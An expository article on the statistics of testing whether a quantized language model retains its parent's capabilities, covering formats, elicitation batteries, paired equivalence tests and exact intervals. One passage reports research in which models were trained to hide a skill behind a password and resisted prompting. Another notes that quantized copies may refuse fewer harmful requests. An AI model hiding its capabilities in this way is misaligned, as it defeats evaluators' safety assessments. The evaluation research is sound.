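# Testing whether a quantized language model keeps its parent's capabilities

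## What quantization changes and what it means to retain a capability

Quantization shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which developers have usually trained and distributed in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the storage to roughly a quarter. A model that needed several graphics processors may then fit on one, and it often runs faster because the hardware reads less data from memory. Quantization also introduces a small rounding error in nearly every weight. Publishers of quantized models tend to report that the copy performs about as well as its parent, the model before quantization, but similar scores are weaker evidence for that claim than they appear.

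### Rounding to a grid

The simplest scheme rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, whose spacing is called the scale. In the symmetric variant described in *Systematic Evaluation of Optimization Techniques for Long-Context Language Models* (2025), the scale is the largest absolute value in a group of weights, divided by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. For 4 bits, the divisor is 7.

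If four weights are 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −3.2, 1.1 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these four integers and the scale, and at run time the software multiplies each integer by the scale to get 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would rise to 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero.

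Because one outlier can make its neighbours round to zero in this way, practical formats give each small block of weights its own scale. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) describes the MXFP4 format, in which 32 weights share one 8-bit exponent and each weight is that exponent's power of two times 0, ±½, ±1, ±1½, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Each weight takes 4 bits plus 1/32 of the shared 8 bits, or 4.25 bits in total.

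Six other names recur in the literature. INT8, FP8 and NF4 are number formats, GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods, and GGUF is a file format. INT8 is an 8-bit integer format with evenly spaced values. FP8 uses some of its eight bits for an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and farther apart elsewhere. NF4 has 16 levels, which suit weights that follow a normal distribution (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026, *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*). GPTQ rounds a trained model's weights in one pass, adjusting those not yet rounded to offset the error already made. AWQ, as *MX+* (2025) summarises it, enlarges the important weight channels before rounding to protect them. GGUF is used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its standard types use blocks of 32 weights, and its "K" types use super-blocks of 256 divided into smaller groups (*Which Quantization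 Should I Use?*, 2026).

Format and method are separate choices, so "4-bit" alone is a poor description of a model. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports four-benchmark averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with only the weights in 4 bits. The 16-bit parent averaged 79.7%. The best 4-bit copy, which used the AWQ method with the NVFP4 format (blocks of 16 values), averaged 77.4%, and the worst, an MXFP4 copy, averaged 73.8%.

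### Weights, activations and the cache

Quantization can round a model's activations and key-value cache as well as its weights. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a given text, and the key-value cache stores some of them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier words. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) uses a common shorthand in which W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W4A4 means both are 4-bit, and W4A4KV4 adds a 4-bit cache. Rounding only the weights helps most when one user is waiting for one answer and reading the weights is the bottleneck. Rounding the activations too lets the chip multiply in low precision, which helps when a server handles many requests at once.

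Activations also contain outliers. LLM.int8(), a method reviewed in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), keeps the outlying dimensions in high precision and puts the rest in INT8. The KV cache is usually quantized to handle long documents, and 8-bit storage halves its size, according to *RTP-LLM* (2026), a description of Alibaba's serving software. Quantizing the cache does not change the model file. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies models whose weights stay fixed while only the cache loses precision. Two services can therefore load the same file and run models that behave differently, so a test result applies to the weights together with the serving settings.

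### Models without a 16-bit parent

Some developers now release models in 4 bits from the start. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, that hold most of the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company post-trained the models with the expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The larger model's file takes 60.8 GiB, compared with about 218 GiB at 16 bits per parameter.

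Many such releases use quantization-aware training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version in which the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights. At each step, the software rounds these weights to FP4, runs the model on the rounded values, and applies the resulting gradient to the master weights, so the model learns to work with the rounding. DeepSeek lists the finished V4 models in a mix of FP4 and FP8 and the base models in FP8, with no 16-bit version of either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports using quantization-aware training from supervised fine-tuning onward.

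When a model is released only in quantized form, users have no 16-bit parent to compare it with. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model's INT4 quantization lossless, but every score on the page comes from the INT4 version, so readers cannot check that claim. Unpacking the weights into a 16-bit file does not recover the parent, because the file holds the same rounded values.

When someone converts a native 4-bit release to another format, that release is the parent, and the comparison should start from it. Kimi K3, for example, has native MXFP4 weights. NVIDIA (2026) offers an NVFP4 copy, and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a conversion to INT4 with one scale per 128 weights instead of the original's one per 32.

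### What an elicitation battery measures

A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, and a careless prompt may fail to show it. Evaluators therefore use an elicitation battery, which is a fixed set of tasks, prompts, tools and scoring rules meant to draw out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as evaluating a model at the upper limit of its abilities, and includes careful prompts and access to external tools among the methods.

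The same weights can produce very different scores depending on the model's reasoning effort and tools. gpt-oss-120b has three reasoning levels, which govern how long it works before it answers. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reports 50.4% at the low level without tools, 92.5% at the high level without tools, and 97.9% at the high level with tools. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 23.9% on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. It scored 44.9% with search, code and browsing tools, and 51.0% in a mode that samples eight attempts and combines them.

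Prompting may miss a capability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill behind a password. Prompts recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but in a code-writing task only further training recovered it from the most resistant models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives models larger token budgets and repeated submissions, but still presents its results as a conservative lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that doesn't say how the capability was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

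Zhuang and colleagues compared three prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that scores varied by 2 to 10 points across templates, though with only 50 questions per template. Quantization to NF4 changed scores by no more than 3.2 points in any of their 16 model-and-benchmark pairs. A different prompt can therefore change a score by more than the point or two that may separate parent and copy, so both models need identical prompts, tools, token budgets and sampling settings.

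Even when both models are tested identically, a battery that is too hard for both reveals little about quantization, because scores already near chance can't fall much further. In October 2024 the software company Red Hat published *We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs*, a study of Llama 3.1 in several formats. On two demanding benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, scores were close to random guessing even at full precision, especially for the smaller models, and gave no clear signal of how much capability quantization had removed.

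### Two uses of a retention claim

A tester may evaluate the quantized copy to learn about the parent, usually because the parent needs too much memory to run. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, ran DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) from public 4-bit copies so that they would fit on the available processors. A loss from quantization could then make the parent look weaker than it is. Suppose a safety policy demands extra safeguards once a model solves 45% of a test battery, and the copy solves 43%. The tester can conclude that the parent is below the threshold only by ruling out a loss of two points or more. A one-sided test is enough, because a copy that outscored its parent would only make the tester too cautious.

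A developer often does the reverse, evaluating the parent and releasing the copy. It also wants to rule out a loss, for its customers' sake, but a gain would be a problem too, because the copy might cross a threshold that the parent stayed below. Copies sometimes do score higher. In *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), a re-quantized MiniMax-M3.1-Flash scored higher than its native release on three of four tasks, which could be due to chance or a real improvement.

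A quantized copy can also match its parent's accuracy but behave differently. For instance, it may solve as many problems but refuse fewer harmful requests. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, who found quantized models that scored within two points of their 16-bit parents but behaved differently. Accuracy tests can't rule out such changes, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests on the copy. Developers that train in 4 bits and test the weights they ship avoid this problem, unless someone else later converts the release.

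### Counting what the copy lost and gained

Both models answer the same items, so each item falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented result for 1,000 items:

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent right** | 650 (both right) | 50 (lost) |
| **Parent wrong** | 42 (gained) | 258 (both wrong) |

The parent scores 70.0% and the copy 69.2%. The net loss is the number of lost items minus the number gained, as a share of all items, which here is (50 − 42) / 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. The discordance rate is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, which here is (50 + 42) / 1,000, or 9.2%. Papers also call it churn, flips or the disagreement rate. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, so quantization may not cause all of the discordance.

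The two averages do not show how many items changed, which affects how strongly a net loss indicates real damage. A copy that lost 8 items and gained none would also show a net loss of 0.8 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, all eight changes would be losses only once in 256 trials, so that result would be good evidence of real damage. Fifty losses against 42 gains is much weaker evidence. The 908 items on which the models agree do not help to decide which model is better, a point that Kübler and colleagues take from the statistician Quinn McNemar, who made it in 1947.

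Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. The standard error of the difference between 70.0% and 69.2% is just under 1.0 point when computed from the paired table, compared with about 2.1 points if the scores are treated as coming from two unrelated sets of questions.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test assumes that the copy is no worse and calculates how likely a result at least as bad as the observed one would then be. With 92 discordant items and even odds on each, 50 or more losses would occur about 23% of the time, so the difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard. Many reports would conclude that the capability was retained, but a true net loss of two points remains quite possible. With a true loss of that size, a sample of 1,000 items would still show a loss of 0.8 points or less roughly one time in ten.

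Zhuang and colleagues distinguish between an effect being small and a test being unable to detect a small effect, which the phrase "small effect" tends to conflate. They calculate that with 500 items and a discordance rate of 10%, a loss must be about 4.0 points or more for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 items, the figure is 8.9 points. All their measured differences were below 4.0 points, and they decline to call those differences zero. They had to assume the discordance rate because they had not kept item-by-item records.

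Published retention claims are often less careful. Red Hat treated overlapping 95% confidence intervals on a 500-prompt chat benchmark as a sign that quantization had minimal impact. The card for *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* offers as evidence of accuracy that all four benchmark scores are within two standard errors of the published ones. Both criteria are easier for a damaged model to meet when the benchmark has fewer items, because the confidence interval and standard error are larger. An equivalence test instead assumes that the two models differ by at least some margin, fixed before the run, and rejects that assumption only if the data exclude a difference that large.

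## The paired equivalence test and the losses it excludes

Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original, and finding no significant difference in a trial doesn't show that. The standard procedure is TOST (two one-sided tests). Schuirmann (1987), working at the US Food and Drug Administration, analyzed its properties in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, and Lakens (2017) adapted it for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. TOST suits quantized models well because the parent and the quantized model both answer each benchmark item, much as a patient in a drug trial can take both drugs.

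### Two hypotheses to reject

The tester first picks a margin m, say 2 points, and then tries to reject two null hypotheses:

- The true net loss is m or more, so the copy is materially worse than its parent.
- The true net loss is −m or less, so the copy is materially better.

If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they declare the models equivalent within m. Otherwise, they have shown neither equivalence nor damage. Schuirmann points out that a further study of the same products could still show they are equivalent.

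Each test measures how far the observed net loss d lies from the margin, in standard errors (SE). For a large sample, the data reject a loss of m or more when (m − d) / SE is at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. They reject a gain of m or more when (d + m) / SE is at least 1.645. Rearranging the two conditions gives

d + 1.645 × SE ≤ m  and  d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m.

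The left-hand sides are the two ends of an ordinary 90% confidence interval, so both tests reject exactly when that interval lies inside the margin.

Two tests at 5% each carry at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, not 10%. The true loss can't be both above m and below −m, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and the tester wrongly declares equivalence only by rejecting that one. The risk reaches 5% when the true loss is exactly on the margin and falls as the loss gets larger.

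Schuirmann was arguing against an older practice he calls the power approach. Drug companies ran an ordinary significance test, and if it found no significant difference, they checked that the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. An evaluator might naturally defend a null benchmark result the same way. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the greater precision makes the same difference significant. TOST gives the opposite result in both cases, because its test statistic must reach 1.81 in a study of that size, and (20 − 10) / 6 is about 1.67 while (20 − 10) / 2 is 5.

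The power approach has no fixed error rate either. Schuirmann calculates that its worst-case chance of passing a drug exactly on the margin is 6.0% in a small study (10 degrees of freedom) and 9.6% in a larger one (40), and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. A benchmark with thousands of items would be near 20%.

### The standard error of a net loss

To find the standard error, score each item +1 if the copy lost it, −1 if the copy gained it and 0 if the two models agree. The average score is the net loss d. Squaring a score gives 1 for every discordant item and 0 for the rest, so the average squared score is the discordance rate p. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, or p − d². For the mean of n independent items,

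variance of the net loss = (p − d²) / n.

This is an old textbook result. Zhuang and colleagues derive it for quantization benchmarks, and so does Singh (2026) in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a toolkit for testing claims that a compressed model matches its original.

In the invented 1,000-item example, the copy lost 50 items and gained 42, so p is 0.092 and d is 0.008. The variance is 0.0919 / 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.96 percentage points. The d² term barely changes the result when d is this small, and planning formulas often drop it.

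If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the variance would be the sum of the two models' own variances:

[0.700 × 0.300 + 0.692 × 0.308] / 1,000 = 0.4231 / 1,000.

Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 2.06 points, and a tester would need 4.6 times as many items to match the precision of the paired test. Pairing requires fewer items because the two models tend to get the same items right. Both are right on 65.0% of items, whereas two unrelated models with these scores would both be right on 48.4%. The difference, 0.1656, is the covariance, and subtracting it twice from the unpaired variance of 0.4231 gives the paired variance of 0.0919.

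Zhuang and colleagues list the assumptions behind the formula, including that the items are independent draws from a larger pool of similar tasks. The interval describes the loss over that pool, so its relevance depends on how representative the items are. Questions about the same passage are not independent, so ten of them carry less information than ten unrelated questions, and the formula gives an interval that is too narrow.

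### Reading the interval

The 90% interval for the 1,000-item example is 0.8 ± 1.645 × 0.96, or about −0.8 to +2.4 points. The battery has excluded losses above 2.4 points but not a loss of 2 points, so the copy fails a 2-point margin. Of the two one-sided tests, the one for a gain of 2 points or more easily rules it out (p-value 0.002), but the one for a loss of 2 points or more has a p-value of about 0.10, twice the 0.05 limit.

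Suppose the tester runs 4,000 items and the rates stay the same, with 200 items lost, 168 gained, and the two models still scoring 70.0% and 69.2%. The standard error halves to 0.48 points, the interval shrinks to about 0.0 to 1.6 points, and the copy passes.

A non-inferiority test drops the hypothesis about gains and checks only whether the data rule out a loss of m or more. The tester uses the upper end of the same 90% interval, which is a one-sided 95% bound on the loss, and ignores the lower end. This makes no difference in the 1,000-item example, because the copy fails at the upper end. If the copy had lost 42 items and gained 50, the interval would run from −2.4 to +0.8 points. It would then be non-inferior at a 2-point margin but not equivalent, because it might be more than 2 points better than its parent. Non-inferiority is enough for a tester who uses the copy to study the parent,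 but a developer who ships the copy needs to test for gains as well as losses.

Papers name these tests differently. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) uses "equivalence" for the one-sided test of whether a new treatment is at most a set amount worse than the standard one. A reader who sees a claim of equivalence therefore needs to check whether the study also tested for gains.

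### When few items change

The interval above relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly when the models disagree on only a few items. Tango simulated paired trials in which the new treatment was truly 10 points worse and the margin was 10 points, so a sound test should pass it about 5% of the time. With 80 pairs and many changes in both directions, the simple formula passed it 5.1% of the time. With 30 pairs and no gains, it passed it almost 19% of the time.

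A copy with a true loss rate of one item in ten will lose at most one item on a 30-item battery about 18% of the time. The simple formula estimates the standard error from those few changes, so the estimate is very small and the copy passes. This case is realistic for quantization, since a damaged copy may well lose a few items on a small battery and gain none.

Tango's alternative, a score test, uses the standard error that would hold if the true loss were exactly at the margin. In the same simulation with 30 pairs, it passed the worse treatment 4.1% of the time. When the two models agree on every item, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, so a single question would be enough to declare equivalence. Tango's test requires at least 133 such items to exclude a 2-point loss.

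Tango applies the test to a trial in which 44 patients used two methods of disinfecting contact lenses. Both methods worked for 43 patients, and only the older, thermal method worked for the other. The original investigators found no significant difference and concluded that the methods were equivalent, but Tango rejects that inference. His interval excludes a shortfall of more than 9.6 percentage points for the newer method, so the method narrowly meets a 10-point margin. The simple formula would have put the limit at 6.0 points, making the evidence look much stronger than it was.

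Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, likewise found that existing paired intervals performed inadequately, and noted that the large-sample formula can give limits outside the possible range. One of the replacements starts from a separate interval for each model's accuracy and combines them with a correction for their correlation. Its formula appears in *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of that statistics package.

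For the 1,000-item example, the three methods give almost the same upper limit, which is 2.38 points by the simple formula, 2.39 by Newcombe's and 2.40 by Tango's. The simple formula is good enough with 92 discordant items, but Tango's interval or an exact method that lists every possible outcome is needed when a battery has only a few discordant items.

### Different, equivalent, both or neither

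A tester can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data, and Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results. The table gives an example of each combination for a 2-point margin, using the 95% interval to test for a difference between the models and the 90% interval to test for equivalence.

| Items | Lost | Gained | Net loss | 90% interval | 95% interval | Different? | Equivalent? |
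|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 42 | 0.8 | −0.78 to 2.38 | −1.08 to 2.68 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 200 | 168 | 0.8 | 0.01 to 1.59 | −0.14 to 1.74 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 840 | 0.8 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 1.22 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60 | 32 | 2.8 | 1.23 to 4.37 | 0.93 to 4.67 | Yes | No |

The first three rows have the same net loss and discordance rate but three different verdicts. With 1,000 items the result is undetermined. With 20,000 items the copy is measurably worse than its parent and also equivalent to it within 2 points. Both are true because the loss is real and smaller than the margin. A developer who ran only a significance test would report degradation from the most precise of the three evaluations but not from the least precise.

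In the 4,000-item row, the 90% interval for the difference barely excludes zero, so a one-sided test for a loss would give a p-value very close to 0.05. Whether the loss counts as significant therefore depends on which difference test is used, but the equivalence verdict does not.

Undetermined results are common when the battery is small. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) uses TOST, with margins fixed in advance, to compare ways of measuring a language model's confidence. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science problems, all three comparisons were undetermined. In one of them, which tested a change of sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero but did not fit inside the margin.

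### Choosing the margin

The mathematics works for any margin, so the verdict is useful only if the margin makes sense. Schuirmann says that experts in medicine and drug formulation should choose it, not the statistician. For a language model, it is best to base the margin on the decision that the test will inform. For example, if a quantized copy scores 43% and a tester wants to use that result to show that the parent is under a 45% safety threshold, the test needs a margin of 2 points.

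Where no such decision exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the available sample could reliably test. With 9.2% discordance, 1,000 items would justify a margin of about 2.8 points and 200 items a margin of about 6.3. The margin then depends on the sample size rather than on how much loss would do harm, and Lakens accepts that such a test can't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. A lab that tests only 200 items could declare equivalence within 6.3 points, but its customers may reasonably consider a 6-point loss large.

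The margin should be no smaller than the background noise. If moving the parent to different hardware shifts its score by half a point, a margin of a quarter of a point would require the copy to match the parent more closely than the parent matches itself across hardware. Noise is a poor reason for a wide margin, though, because some of it, such as the effect of prompt wording, disappears when both models get the same prompt. The scoring rule has to be fixed along with the margin, because changing it can shift scores by more than any sensible margin could absorb. Singh scored one set of mathematics answers from a single unquantized model with two standard answer-extraction filters and got 23.2% and 56.6%. The stricter filter had rejected many correct answers because the model put a dollar sign in front of the number.

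The tester should also compare the margin with the parent's score above chance. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores 25% on average. A parent at 70% is 45 points above chance, and a 2-point margin allows the copy to lose about 4% of that. A parent at 31% is only 6 points above chance, so the same margin allows the copy to lose a third. The tester can instead set the margin as a share of the score above chance. A 5% share gives a margin of 2.25 points for the first parent and 0.3 for the second. Showing equivalence within 0.3 points would take tens of thousands of items at the discordance rate used here, which is a good reason to choose an easier battery.

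Whatever its source, the margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer who finds an interval of −0.8 to +2.4 could announce a margin of 2.5 points and declare success. Since every interval fits inside some margin, a test run that way can never fail, and the 5% error rate no longer applies. The interval is still valid, so the developer can report that the data exclude losses above 2.4 points, and a customer who had already decided to tolerate 3 points can use that result.

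Margins taken from results can also make the evidence look worse than it is. In an audit of published equivalence claims, Singh at first used each source's largest reported accuracy difference as its margin. By that measure, five claims rested on too few items. Singh later withdrew the analysis because no one had adopted those differences as a standard, and returned to the 2-point margin registered at the start. With that margin, only one of the 11 assessable claims had too few items.

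### How many items the test needs

A tester planning a battery wants a good chance of passing a copy that deserves to pass. Suppose the copy's true net loss is zero. The observed loss will still vary around zero with a standard error of √(p/n), and the copy passes only if the observed loss is closer to zero than m − 1.645 × SE. It can fail by appearing too much worse or too much better. For an 80% chance of passing, the total risk of failure is 20%, which leaves 10% for each side. A normal variable exceeds 1.282 standard errors 10% of the time, so the margin must satisfy

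m = (1.645 + 1.282) × √(p/n), which gives n = 8.56 × p / m².

With a discordance rate of 9.2% and a 2-point margin, the paired test requires 1,970 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples that number to about 7,880. Ignoring the pairing would raise the number required for a 2-point margin to about 9,000.

With the 1,000-item battery, therefore, even a copy with no true loss would have had only a 34% chance of passing. Below about 620 items, the 90% interval is wider than the range from −2 to +2, so the copy could not pass even if it lost and gained the same number of items.

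Most quantized copies do lose something, and the requirement rises quickly when they do. If the true loss is δ, the distance to the margin on that side shrinks from m to m − δ. The distance on the other side grows, and the risk of failing there soon becomes negligible. Nearly all of the 20% then belongs to one side, for which the normal value is 0.842, and the formula becomes approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p − δ²) / (m − δ)² = 6.18 × (p − δ²) / (m − δ)².

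The table shows the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing, with a 2-point margin and 9.2% discordance.

| True net loss (points) | Equivalence test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,970 | 1,420 |
| 0.5 | 2,570 | 2,530 |
| 0.8 | 3,950 | 3,950 |
| 1.0 | 5,680 | 5,680 |
| 1.5 | 22,700 | 22,700 |
| 1.9 | 567,000 | 567,000 |

A copy with a true loss of 1.9 points is within the margin, but no ordinary benchmark is large enough to show it. Planning for a loss of exactly zero is the most optimistic choice, so a tester who expects a loss of about a point should either plan for nearly three times as many test items as a zero loss would require or justify a wider margin before the run.

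### A correction to published item counts

Singh's toolkit includes tables of the number of items needed to certify equivalence, intended for testers to look up. They rest on the formula

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m]²,

which Singh describes as giving 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing, when the true difference is zero. At zero difference, however, the value for power should be 1.282. With 0.842, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of rejecting its own null hypothesis, but the copy has to pass both. The observed loss can't be too high and too low at the same time, so the two 20% risks of failure don't overlap and they add up to 40%. The stated counts give about 60% power, and they need to rise by about 39% to reach 80%.

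Appendix E.1 of the paper explains that the 1.645 is used because TOST consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, but it does not discuss how to divide the risk of failure between them. Lakens's formula divides the risk equally and uses the normal value for one half. For two separate groups and a bound of 0.1 standard deviations, Lakens gives 1,713 observations per group at 80% power, which matches exact calculations. Using 0.842 in the same formula would give 1,237.

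The slip also reverses which test needs more items. Singh states that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than certifying equivalence within it, while Lakens states that equivalence tests need slightly more. The multiplier is (1.960 + 0.842)², or 7.85, for an ordinary two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, and 8.56 for the equivalence test. Equivalence therefore needs about 9% more items, as Lakens says. Singh's multiplier of 6.18 makes it appear to need 21% fewer.

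At the median discordance rate in Singh's data, 12%, the correction raises the number of items needed for a 2-point margin from 1,855 to about 2,570. Singh warns that the counts are lower bounds because any true loss would raise them, but the correction applies even when the loss is zero. It affects only the planning of new evaluations, since a test on collected data uses the interval and needs no power formula. The tables can still be used as printed for a non-inferiority test, where the copy can fail on one side only and 0.842 is the right value.

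## Enumerated intervals for small batteries

The paired test needs about 2,000 items to show equivalence within 2 points, but many elicitation batteries are far smaller because each task takes a lot of work to write, run and grade. A set of long agent tasks may have only 20 or 60. If the copy fails two tasks that the parent solved and solves one that the parent failed, the normal approximation relies on a standard error estimated from only three events.

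Tango's simulations showed that this estimate can be far too small. The bell curve is also symmetric, whereas a small count of losses is skewed because it can't fall below zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, by simulating batteries of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

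To build an enumerated interval, the tester lists the results the battery could have produced, calculates the probability of each for a given true loss, and excludes the losses that make the observed result too unlikely. This calculation does not rely on the bell curve.

### An exact limit on the share of items lost

The simplest version counts only the items that the parent got right and the copy got wrong. If the copy loses a share u of the whole pool of similar tasks, the chance that n independent items include no loss is (1 − u)^n. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

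u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 items this gives 13.9%, so a copy that loses nothing on a 20-item battery may still lose about one item in seven across the pool. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If the copy loses L items, the limit is the value of u at which the chance of L or fewer losses is 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to L) C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05.

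The table gives the limits in percentage points.

| Items | None lost | 1 lost | 2 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

This is the upper end of the two-sided 90% Clopper-Pearson interval, which the Python library SciPy can compute.

The same number bounds the net loss, because gains can only reduce it. With 2 items lost and 1 gained out of 60, the observed net loss is 1.7 points and its upper limit is 10.1 points. The simple normal formula would give a limit of 6.4. The same calculation for the one gained item shows that the copy is at most 7.7 points better than its parent. These results therefore establish equivalence only for margins wider than 10.1 points.

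Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For no losses in 20 items, the Wilson limit is 11.9 points. But a copy with a true loss of 12% would lose none of 20 items 7.8% of the time, so the Wilson limit would wrongly exclude that loss more often than the stated 5%. The Wilson interval does well in their simulations, which average over a wide range of true accuracies, but a claim to have excluded a particular loss needs an error rate that holds for that loss. This is a good reason to accept the wider Clopper-Pearson limit. Tango's score test has the same weakness as the Wilson interval. At a 2-point margin, the test needs at least 133 items, and a copy that truly loses 2% of items and gains none would pass it on a battery of that size 6.8% of the time. The exact Clopper-Pearson limit requires 149 items.

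Ignoring the gains raises the limit only slightly when there is one gain, but substantially when there are many. In the earlier example, with 50 items lost and 42 gained out of 1,000, the limit on the share lost is about 6.3 points, compared with 2.4 from the paired interval.

### Listing every possible table

An unconditional exact interval uses the gains as well. Each item is lost, gained or unchanged, so n items can produce (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 different tables of counts, or 1,891 tables for 60 items. The probability of each table depends on the true net loss and also on the true discordance rate, which nobody knows. The method deals with this by assuming the least favourable rate:

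1. Pick a candidate net loss, such as 9 points.
2. Rank all the tables by how strongly each suggests that the true loss is smaller than 9 points, and keep the observed table and every table that ranks at least as high.
3. Pick a discordance rate and add up the probabilities of the tables kept.
4. Repeat step 3 over the whole range of possible discordance rates. The largest total is the p-value for a 9-point loss.
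5. Repeat all of this for other candidate losses. The limit is the loss above which every p-value is below 5%.

Suppose the copy loses 2 of 60 items and gains 1, and the possible tables are ranked by Tango's score statistic. If the true loss is 9 points and the copy never gains an item, the tables kept have a total probability of 2.4%. The total is about 3.5% at a gain rate of 1% or 2% and stays below 5% at higher rates, so the data exclude a 9-point loss. For an 8-point loss, the total reaches 5.5% at a gain rate of 2%, so that loss remains possible. The exact limit is therefore between 8 and 9 points, tighter than the binomial limit of 10.1.

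The ranking in step 2 matters because ranking the tables by net loss alone would give a limit above 20 points. The worst case would then be a copy that disagrees with its parent on every item, where the net loss varies widely by chance. The score statistic divides by a standard error, so a table with many changes in both directions doesn't count as strong evidence of a small loss. Testers can also restrict the search in step 4 to discordance rates compatible with the data, provided they add to the p-value the small chance that the true rate lies outside that range.

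With 60 items, 1,000 discordance rates and 200 candidate losses, the program evaluates about 380 million probabilities, which a laptop can handle. A 1,000-item battery has 501,501 possible tables and takes about 265 times as long, but the earlier 1,000-item example doesn't need an exact method.

An exact McNemar test, which many papers report, tests only whether losses and gains are equally likely among the discordant items, so it doesn't show which net losses the data exclude. With k discordant items, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^k, so it can't produce a small p-value when k is small. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026), a study of quantized models using tools in Polish, began with three test instances at each level of an arithmetic task. Three instances can't give a p-value below 0.25, so Prejzner built a larger set.

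### Resampling whole tasks

Some batteries consist of a few large tasks with graded scores instead of many pass-or-fail items. Suppose six tasks, each graded out of 100, show losses of 0, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 12 points, an average of 4. The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws six tasks at random from these six, allowing repeats, and averages their losses. It does this thousands of times and takes percentiles of the averages.

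Six tasks are few enough to enumerate every resample instead of drawing them at random. There are 6^6 = 46,656 ordered resamples, but only 462 distinct ones, because order doesn't affect the average. Weighting each distinct resample by the number of orderings that produce it gives the complete distribution. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 1.3 and 7.0 points, so the enumerated 90% interval excludes zero.

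A sign-flip test of the same data gives a different result. If quantization made no difference, each task would be as likely to show a gain as a loss of the same size, so all 2^6 = 64 sign patterns for the six tasks would be equally likely. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so 4 of the 64 patterns give an average loss at least as large as the observed one, and the one-sided p-value is 4/64, or 6.3%. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), a study of automated research, gives the rule that m nonzero differences can't produce a two-sided p-value below 2^(1−m). With four tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 12.5% two-sided and 6.3% one-sided, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

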